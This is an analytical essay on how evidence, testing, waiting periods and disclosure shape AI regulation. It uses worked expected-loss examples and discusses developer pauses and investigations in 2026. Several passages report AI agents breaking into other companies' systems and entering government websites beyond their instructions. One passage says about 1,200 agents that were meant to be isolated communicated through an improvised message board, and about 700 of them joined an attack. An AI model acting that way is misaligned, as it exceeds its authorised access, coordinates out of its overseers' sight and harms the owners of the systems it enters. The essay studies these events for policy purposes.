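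The result also assumes that the evidence arrives whatever the planner does. Some evidence about AI comes only from use, so a restriction can keep it from arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the risks arise when people deploy AI, have good reason to worry about this. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that dangers can also appear in testing, but laboratory tests will not show what millions of customers do with a model.

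David Collingridge described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the AI version an "evidence dilemma" because capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

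Testing is attractive because it could resolve both dilemmas by providing knowledge earlier, while control is still easy. How well it does so depends on what happens while the test runs.

### While the test runs

In the running example so far, results arrive instantly. Suppose instead that a dangerous system left unrestricted has a chance *d* of doing its harm before the result arrives.

If the test result is instant, a dangerous system causes an average loss of 28 units. The test catches it 80% of the time, for a loss of 10, and misses it 20% of the time, for a loss of 100. If the harm comes before the result, the loss is 100, which is 72 more than the average with an instant result. The concerned expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, so the delay raises the expected loss from 6 to 6 + 14.4*d*. The sceptic thinks the chance is 1%, so the delay raises it from 0.775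 to 0.775 + 0.72*d*.

Once *d* exceeds about 28%, the concerned expert does better to restrict the system at once than to leave it unrestricted during testing. For the sceptic, testing stops being worthwhile at about 31%. Above that, even a positive result would not raise the sceptic's estimate to 10%, because the system would already have had a good chance to do harm and would not have done so. The two limits are close even though the concerned expert thinks danger is 20 times as likely as the sceptic does. If a dangerous system had a 10% chance of doing its harm in each month, the test would have to finish within about three months for the concerned expert and three and a half for the sceptic.

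A temporary restriction could remove this danger, but it would have a cost, *c*. For the concerned expert, testing under such a restriction is better than choosing without a test only if *c* is below 4, while for the sceptic *c* must be below 0.225. If the permanent restriction's cost of 10 is spread evenly over two years, the concerned expert would accept a temporary restriction of up to 292 days, and the sceptic would accept one of up to about 16 days.

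The table takes *d* as 10% and *c* as 1.

| Expected loss | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice without a test | 1 | 10 |
| Test, no restriction meanwhile | 0.85 | 7.44 |
| Test under a temporary restriction | 1.78 | 7 |

Both experts want the test, but they disagree about what to do while it runs. The concerned expert would like the temporary restriction, while the sceptic would rather have no test than accept it. They can still agree to test without a restriction, because each prefers that to acting alone. If *d* were 30%, the concerned expert would reject that deal, and only a precaution with a loss of less than 0.225 would satisfy both. Keeping the weights private might be one, as might limiting the system to a few hundred users, if it removed most of the danger.

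Developers can also benefit from delay. One that expects a bad result and profits from every month without a restriction will prefer a slow test, even if the test itself is honest.

### Calls for more evidence

Other industries have used requests for evidence in this way. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history *Merchants of Doubt*. In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased research and told the public there was not yet enough evidence to act.

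To show how familiar the language is, they print three quotations and ask the reader to guess the source of each. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The second is from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The third is from a letter opposing SB 1047 that Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues sent to Governor Newsom in 2024.

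S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay in the 1960s and 1970s. After leaving the company, Green wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but a weaker reason to think that the people who want to wait are wrong about AI. People who use similar words may have different motives, and Casper and colleagues themselves say that those who call for evidence-based AI policy are a diverse group. The cases are also famous because the danger turned out to be real. In a less famous case, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 1977 to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban, ordered further study and required a warning label in the meantime. Later research found that the rats'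 tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

In that case, Congress asked for more evidence and also took steps to get it. Casper and colleagues favour process rules that would do the same, and they note that governments tend to invest too little in seeking evidence. A tobacco executive who asked for more research in 1965, by contrast, was not offering to open the company's files. A duty to produce the evidence, a deadline, and some commitment about what will follow therefore distinguish a sincere request from a stalling tactic.

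Governments can also gather evidence and tighten restrictions at the same time. Casper and colleagues note that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible and to hold regular scientific reviews. In 1990, with stronger evidence, they agreed to phase the chemicals out entirely.

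### Fixing the response in advance

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, is the best-known attempt to tie evidence to action in AI. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay deployment or even development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it. The developer doesn't have to slow down before such a capability appears.

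A company can abandon a conditional promise when the condition comes close to being met. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the less careful ones might set the pace. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. Amodei still writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise includes no stated test for whether that condition has been met.

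An if-then rule also has to cover unclear evidence. If a test breaks down halfway, the sceptic will want to leave the system alone and the concerned expert will want to restrict it, so they will still disagree unless the rule names a default. OpenAI chose the cautious default in August 2026 for its forthcoming Astra model. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards, even during development, for a model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI tightened its controls because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the same default on a much shorter timescale. When monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false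 alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

Winter and Bullock are more concerned with the time that governments need to respond. They propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the institutions, legal powers and sources of information they would need to regulate well later. They recommend reporting duties, protected channels for whistleblowers, information sharing between allied governments, and definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. They also want governments to be able to test models before release, under both voluntary and compulsory schemes. They explicitly assume that such capacity takes a long time to build.

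The delay calculation supports them on this point, because a test result can prevent harm only once someone acts on it. If a test takes one month and the legislature takes another year to pass a law, a dangerous system with a 10% monthly chance of causing harm will probably have done so by then. A regulator that already has the legal power and the staff can act in days.

They are less convincing about costs. They describe the burden on companies as negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the expense, but compulsory testing before release would certainly burden developers. They also argue that if AI may soon transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost, but someone who wants an immediate pause could use the same reasoning. Their proposal also does not reassure sceptics who fear how officials will use the new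 powers.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether a developer will act on what it learns. Its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, but continued smaller runs. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August, and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

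OpenAI paused training again when it found that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. During that time, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

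So a company with billions of dollars at stake responded to evidence within weeks, which supports premise 3. But both training pauses came after models had entered other people's systems, which is the late, expensive stage that Collingridge described. Internal testing and researchers' concerns led to the extra controls on Astra and the delay to GPT-6.1 without an outside incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the second pause, proposes that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. That would make the evidence available earlier, though OpenAI concedes that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

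Competitors read the same evidence differently. In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By the end of November, it had delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

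Amodei's November essay proposed a more regular kind of delay. A company that trained a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself, and that period may lengthen over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)).

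Whether these waits are long enough depends on how long a serious evaluation takes. OpenAI's work on Astra gives one indication. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level, and announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. OpenAI also had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. For comparison, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, although it was reviewing the company's work rather than testing a single model.

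| Interval | Kind | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second training pause | pause | 11 |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | wait | 14 |
| OpenAI's assessment of Astra | evaluation | 25 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | delay | 42 |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | wait | 60–90 |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | evaluation | 77 |

Anthropic's 14 days would not have covered either evaluation unless the evaluators had started before training ended. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would comfortably cover an assessment like Astra's, and the upper end of that range would also cover a review like METR's. A 45-day provisional suspension under the FRONTIER Act would expire before a review like METR's was finished. But 25 days was enough only because OpenAI was asking about a capability it could test directly. It is much harder to determine whether a model would pursue harmful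 aims if it had the opportunity, and nobody knows how long that would take.

A wait does not by itself ensure that anyone uses the time. Amodei's other principles partly address this, since they include compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block training or release. Combined with these, the wait could work like the temporary restriction in the running example, but it is narrower because it applies only to AI research. A company could still sell the model or use it for other work, and the wait would not prevent any harms from those uses.

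A waiting period would also slow progress less than its length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled the effects for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this model, a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, and its six-week delay to a training run would postpone them by two or three days. These are medians from wide distributions. The effects are small partly because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

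### Precaution before measurement

Some concerned experts think all of this is in the wrong order. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car because they can't see the edge. He likened Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow down to 50, but after reading the second, he revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

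The argument behind the metaphor is that nobody can measure the danger without being exposed to it. Testers can examine a system only after someone has built it, and in summer 2026 models broke into companies' systems during tests. In the running example, *d* starts to rise before the test begins. Lifland adds that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, so a 90-day wait cannot produce the result that matters. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

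In the meantime, a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. If a dangerous design fails once in 50 launches and a safe one never fails, nine clean launches lower the concerned expert's probability that the design is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%.

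Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues for precaution using the maximin rule, under which regulators who cannot quantify a risk of catastrophe should choose the policy with the best worst case. In the running example, the worst case is a loss of 10 under a restriction and 100 without one. Following the test also has a worst case of 100, because the test can miss a danger. Maximin therefore favours restricting the system at once, and a test that can miss a danger has no value under this rule.

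The rule would recommend the same restriction even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Tokson avoids this by applying the rule only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned expert who puts it at 20% disagree about whether it is nontrivial. The rule also gives no clear answer if a restriction could itself lead to disaster. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland takes this risk seriously and argues that if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States should fall back on resuming development as slowly as it could without losing.

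The strongest reply to the case for precaution first is that a pause also requires measurement. Lifland would lift the restrictions once people know with high confidence how to build such systems safely, which they can learn only from evidence. An international agreement would need inspectors who could detect violations. Concerned experts also have to persuade people who are not yet concerned, and few expect to do that by argument alone.

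The best choice also depends on who holds power. A concerned expert who runs the government should restrict the system at once if *d* is above 28%. If a sceptic runs it, the alternative to a test is no protection, with an expected loss of 20, so the concerned expert should accept a test without any temporary restriction unless *d* is above 97%. The concerned expert could instead hold out for a full restriction, but with *d* at 50%, the test leaves them with an expected loss of 13.2, so holding out is better only if they put their chance of getting the restriction above 68%.

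That figure depends heavily on the test. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous systems, as someone might expect of today's misalignment tests, a 14% chance of winning the full restriction would be enough to justify holding out for it. Much of the disagreement between concerned experts who want to test first and those who want to stop first may therefore be about how good the tests are.

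## Who decides what is measured

A test can be honestly run, accurate and on time and still serve the interests of whoever designed it. Before any results come in, someone has to choose what question the test should answer, what score counts as dangerous, what data the testers may see and who will receive the results.

### Persuading someone with an honest test

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, calculated how much a party can gain by choosing what is measured. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and may choose any investigation, but must report its full outcome. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates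 every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty. This meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts them all, even knowing how the prosecutor chose the investigation.

A developer can do the same to a regulator in the running example. Suppose the regulator's prior is 20%, so without a test they would restrict every system. The developer designs a test that passes every safe system and 44% of dangerous ones. The 80% of systems that are safe then pass, along with another 8.9% that are dangerous, for a total of about 89%. A system that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is just low enough for the regulator not to restrict it. The regulator's expected loss is 8.9 from dangerous systems that pass and 1.1 from restricting those that fail. The total is 10, the same as with no test, but the developer now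 sells 89% of its systems instead of none.

An advocate of restriction can use the same method on a regulator whose prior is 1%, by choosing a test that fails every dangerous system and 9% of safe ones. About 10% of systems then fail, and each has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is just enough to justify a restriction. The regulator therefore restricts the systems that fail, although about nine out of ten of them are safe. The regulator's expected loss is 1, again the same as with no test.

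Nobody lies in either case, and the designers can publish their methods, error rates and results in full. Registering tests in advance exposes missing results, but it does not solve the problem either. Kamenica and Gentzkow say their model fits registered drug trials well, along with studies of smoking that tobacco companies commissioned from third parties.

This kind of persuasion works only on someone who would otherwise do what the designer doesn't want. A regulator who puts the risk at 1% already lets the developer sell, so a test can only hurt the developer. The same company may therefore offer tests to a worried regulator and oppose them under a relaxed one, while advocates of restriction may do the reverse.

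These designs assume that a perfect test exists and that the designer has blunted it. Nobody has a perfect test for AI, but an imperfect test can be blunted too. Suppose the best available test, as in the running example, flags 80% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. The developer could give the regulator a version that flags only 57% and 3.6% respectively, perhaps by raising the score that counts as dangerous. The share of systems that pass would rise from 80% to 86%, and the test's value to the regulator would fall from 4 units to zero.

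The regulator can protect themselves by setting a stricter standard in advance than they would otherwise use. If they require a probability of danger of 5% or less, the developer has to use the full test, because no blunter version can meet that standard. The regulator then recovers all 4 units. But they have to keep to the standard even when a blunted test leaves the probability at 8% and they would be tempted to let the system through.

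A slanted test is hard to spot because it can look excellent to the designer's allies. The table shows what each test is worth to the sceptic at 1% and the concerned expert at 20%.

| Test | Flags dangerous systems | Flags safe systems | Value to sceptic | Value to concerned expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 80% | 5% | 0.225 | 4 |
| Developer's design | 56% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Advocate's design | 100% | 9% | 0 | 7.3 |

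The sceptic prefers the test with no false alarms, and the concerned expert prefers the one that misses nothing. Each could therefore praise their preferred test in good faith and be puzzled that the other side calls it rigged.

### Capability and real use

Capability tests measure what a model could do, while studies of real use measure what people do with it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects the questions that come after them. *Reality Check* (2025) makes the related complaint that tests of a model's output do not capture long-term consequences in schools, hospitals, finance and employment.

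A capability test is a little like the advocate's design. A well-run test seldom misses a system that could cause harm, but it flags many that never will. A study of recorded harm is more like the developer's design, since it raises few false alarms but misses every danger that hasn't appeared yet. So when concerned experts ask for capability tests and sceptics ask for studies of recorded harm, each side may be asking for the evidence most likely to change its own mind.

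Companies hold much of the evidence about how AI is used. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse the company had disrupted. The cases include a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and the development of electronic-warfare software in China. Narayanan and Kapoor said this kind of information was missing. However, Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and a list of disrupted cases doesn't show how many went undetected.

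Evaluators can also choose questions by starting from what governments can do about the answers. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how the research organisation RAND does this. Evaluators may pick a capability because it connects to policymakers' existing concerns and to tools they already have, such as export controls, even if it is not the most worrying capability in isolation. This is sound value-of-information reasoning, but if everyone worked this way, nobody would study dangers for which governments have no tools, and governments would have little reason to create those tools. The approach described in the talk partly allows for this because it also includes results that point to promising new policies.

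### What a score means

A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam tests memorised knowledge, which suits language models, much more than it tests a lawyer's practical skills. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Evaluators' preference for questions with clear answers produces this bias even if nobody intends it.

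Forecasters have the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity". Its writers defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, to make the answer unambiguous. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but with parity defined this way, we can learn little from that forecast about when AI could do most people's jobs.

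Poor validity can also hide danger. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Training a model to pass an alignment benchmark can make its score misleading in a similar way.

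An invalid test does not always favour the same side. An inflated capability score can alarm concerned experts and also help the company's marketing, while an inflated safety score reassures everyone. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that tests often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Stanford HAI's brief *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a framework for working out which claims about a model its test results support. The claim that a model passes the bar exam may be well supported even when the claim that it can practise law is not.

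### Marginal risk

Governments can also influence research by telling scientists what evidence they want. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is marginal risk, the danger an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools. Policymakers and advisory bodies have endorsed this standard for comparing open models with proprietary ones.

The standard is basically right for choosing a policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will carry out a biological attack with existing tools, and a new model would raise that chance to 1.3%. Restricting the model can prevent only the extra 0.3 percentage points. A study that reported the full 1.3% as the risk from AI would make the restriction look more than four times as useful as it is.

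Choosing a baseline for added risk is difficult. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1%, ten models appear in succession, and each adds 0.3 percentage points. The rule is to restrict any model that adds at least 0.5 points. If evaluators compare each model with the one before, all ten pass and the risk rises to 4%. If they compare each with a world without AI, the second model fails because the first two together add 0.6 points. Its developer can fairly reply that the first model is already available, so stopping the second would prevent an increase of only 0.3 points. That argument applies only after the first model is released, so a government that wants to limit the total risk has to consider the whole series before then.

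A moving baseline favours developers, while a fixed one strengthens the case for restriction. The standard also requires a comparison with people who don't have the model, which makes studies slower and more expensive. Whoever benefits from the policy in force during the studies will have little reason to speed them up.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in April 2025 that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already widely available online. That is a claim about marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology, and researchers have to check it again for each more capable model. Counting only marginal risk makes hardly any difference for loss of control, because a search engine cannot resist being shut down and nearly all of the risk that an AI system will do so is therefore marginal.

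### Who supplies the evidence

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. It is a particular worry for AI because regulators depend on technical knowledge that the companies produce. In one version of the theory, companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can match.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American regulations and requests for information about AI, and found roughly the opposite. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

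Self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations of several kinds, although Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work most, as an earlier study had found in public health. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

This is good evidence against one channel of capture, which is all that Tran and colleagues claim. They could not tell whether any citation influenced a regulator, and they note that industry also has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may be leaving legal citations to them. A company can also influence a regulator without citing anything, by supplying facts that only it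 knows. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, influence comes from choosing which evidence exists rather than from supplying a lot of it.

Opponents of regulation can also make accusations of capture. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for waiting periods and compulsory testing "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who makes the general argument that a rule matching one group's preferences does not prove capture. Anthropic might support such a plan because it feared a catastrophe or because it wanted to burden its competitors, so its support is weak evidence either way.

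The plan's waiting period would often bind Anthropic itself and give slower rivals time to catch up, which would be an odd thing for a market leader to seek out of self-interest. The charge of self-interest is more plausible for compulsory testing and resident evaluators, because they cost a new entrant a larger share of its budget. It is most plausible for the design of the tests, because a regulator with few experts of its own would probably borrow methods from the companies that know the models best.

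### The unpublished federal framework

After the June executive order on early access to models, Trump administration officials wrote a voluntary framework for testing and reviewing models before release, but outsiders cannot judge who shaped it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

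The first release, in September, ran to 132 pages, with almost everything of substance blacked out. It showed little except that two senior White House technology officials were involved. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" it names, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

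On 30 October, nearly three months after the request, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this was despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government did have to supply an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reported that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

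Secrecy makes the results of such a review almost useless to the public. To interpret a pass, people need to know how often a dangerous model would also pass, and nobody outside the process can estimate that. The public also can't check whether companies helped set the pass mark when the criteria are secret. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

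Some of this could reasonably be kept secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions, and some questions might help an attacker. But the government could publish its legal authority, its pass marks and the names of those who decide without revealing the questions.

Records requests are a poor substitute for a duty to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that even simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days in fiscal year 2025. That is almost twice the longest initial waiting period Amodei has suggested.

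Publishing everything to everyone would not be enough either. Allison-Hope and Wallace point out that investors, governments, campaigners and AI researchers make different decisions and so need different information. They borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could influence the reader's decision. This is close to the value of information, and it implies that a company cannot know what is material without knowing who will read the report. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.)

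### Evidence before verification

Much of the discussion in autumn 2026 was about having outsiders verify AI companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says this is premature because the claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence about loss of control and to publish as much of it as possible.

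Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely do privately because sharing with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, because leniency is harder to hide when readers can see the evidence behind a verdict.

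Publishing the evidence also undoes one of the tricks described above. If a developer weakens a test by moving the pass mark, anyone with the underlying scores can apply their own pass mark. But publication can't provide evidence on questions that nobody tested.

Cotra's example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Cotra and two other investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

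The report is unusually open about the terms METR worked under. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR stated at the top that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

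The choice of questions probably mattered more than the redactions. Shortly before the two sides agreed on terms, METR had published a list of what such an investigation should cover, as part of a proposal that companies log incidents and open the worst ones to deeper study (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones on that list. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreed questions omitted three topics from METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Those three topics matter more than most of the seven questions for estimating the danger from future models.

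The investigation also focused on a single week in July. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to OpenAI, other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms. METR gives a more favorable account, saying that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them much fuller data when they pointed out gaps. Both accounts can be true, since a company can limit the questions an investigation covers and still share data generously on those questions.

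Because METR published its list first, readers can see what the agreement excluded. Other investigators could easily do the same. A federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony would be a stronger remedy, and two experts quoted by Common Dreams have called for one. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had OpenAI's consent.

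### A test that opponents could design together

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend funding adversarial collaborations. The 2023 collaboration found that the two sides mostly wanted answers to different questions, but they don't have to agree on one if a neutral body can run a test for each side.

Suppose it runs both slanted tests from the running example on the same system. If the system fails the developer's test, it is certainly dangerous, because that test never flags a safe system. If it passes the advocate's test, it is certainly safe. The sceptic and the concerned expert, who always disagree without a test, now disagree only when the system passes the developer's test and fails the advocate's. If the tests' errors are independent, the sceptic expects this about 9% of the time and the concerned expert about 16%.

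They still need a rule for mixed results, and its design matters a great deal.

| Expected loss | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice without a test | 1 | 10 |
| Both tests, restrict if mixed | 1 | 2.7 |
| Both tests, leave alone if mixed | 0.5 | 10 |
| Both tests, toss a coin if mixed | 0.75 | 6.4 |
| Both tests, original test decides if mixed | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Either fixed default gives all of the benefit to one side. A coin toss is fairer, and a third test is better for both sides than a coin toss. Using the three tests together also suits people with more extreme estimates. A sceptic at 0.12% and someone at 50% both expect to gain from it, although a binding rule based on the original test alone made things worse for both.

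People who disagree about policy can still agree on a testing procedure. Each side would nominate a test and publish the questions it wanted answered, including any that the company refused to answer. They would agree in advance on the pass marks and on how to interpret mixed results. An evaluator with several unrelated funders would then run the tests and release the underlying data. Developers are harder to persuade than sceptics, because a developer may want its system to pass whether or not it is safe. A developer will volunteer if it would otherwise face a restriction. If not, it will take part only if the law requires it.

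The calculation is optimistic because it relies on one test that never raises a false alarm and another that never misses a danger. The first is nearly achievable, because a well-documented case of an AI system causing serious harm is hard to dismiss. Nobody has anything close to the second, which is the test that would reassure concerned experts. That test therefore needs research most, and sceptics who want fewer restrictions have good reason to help fund it.
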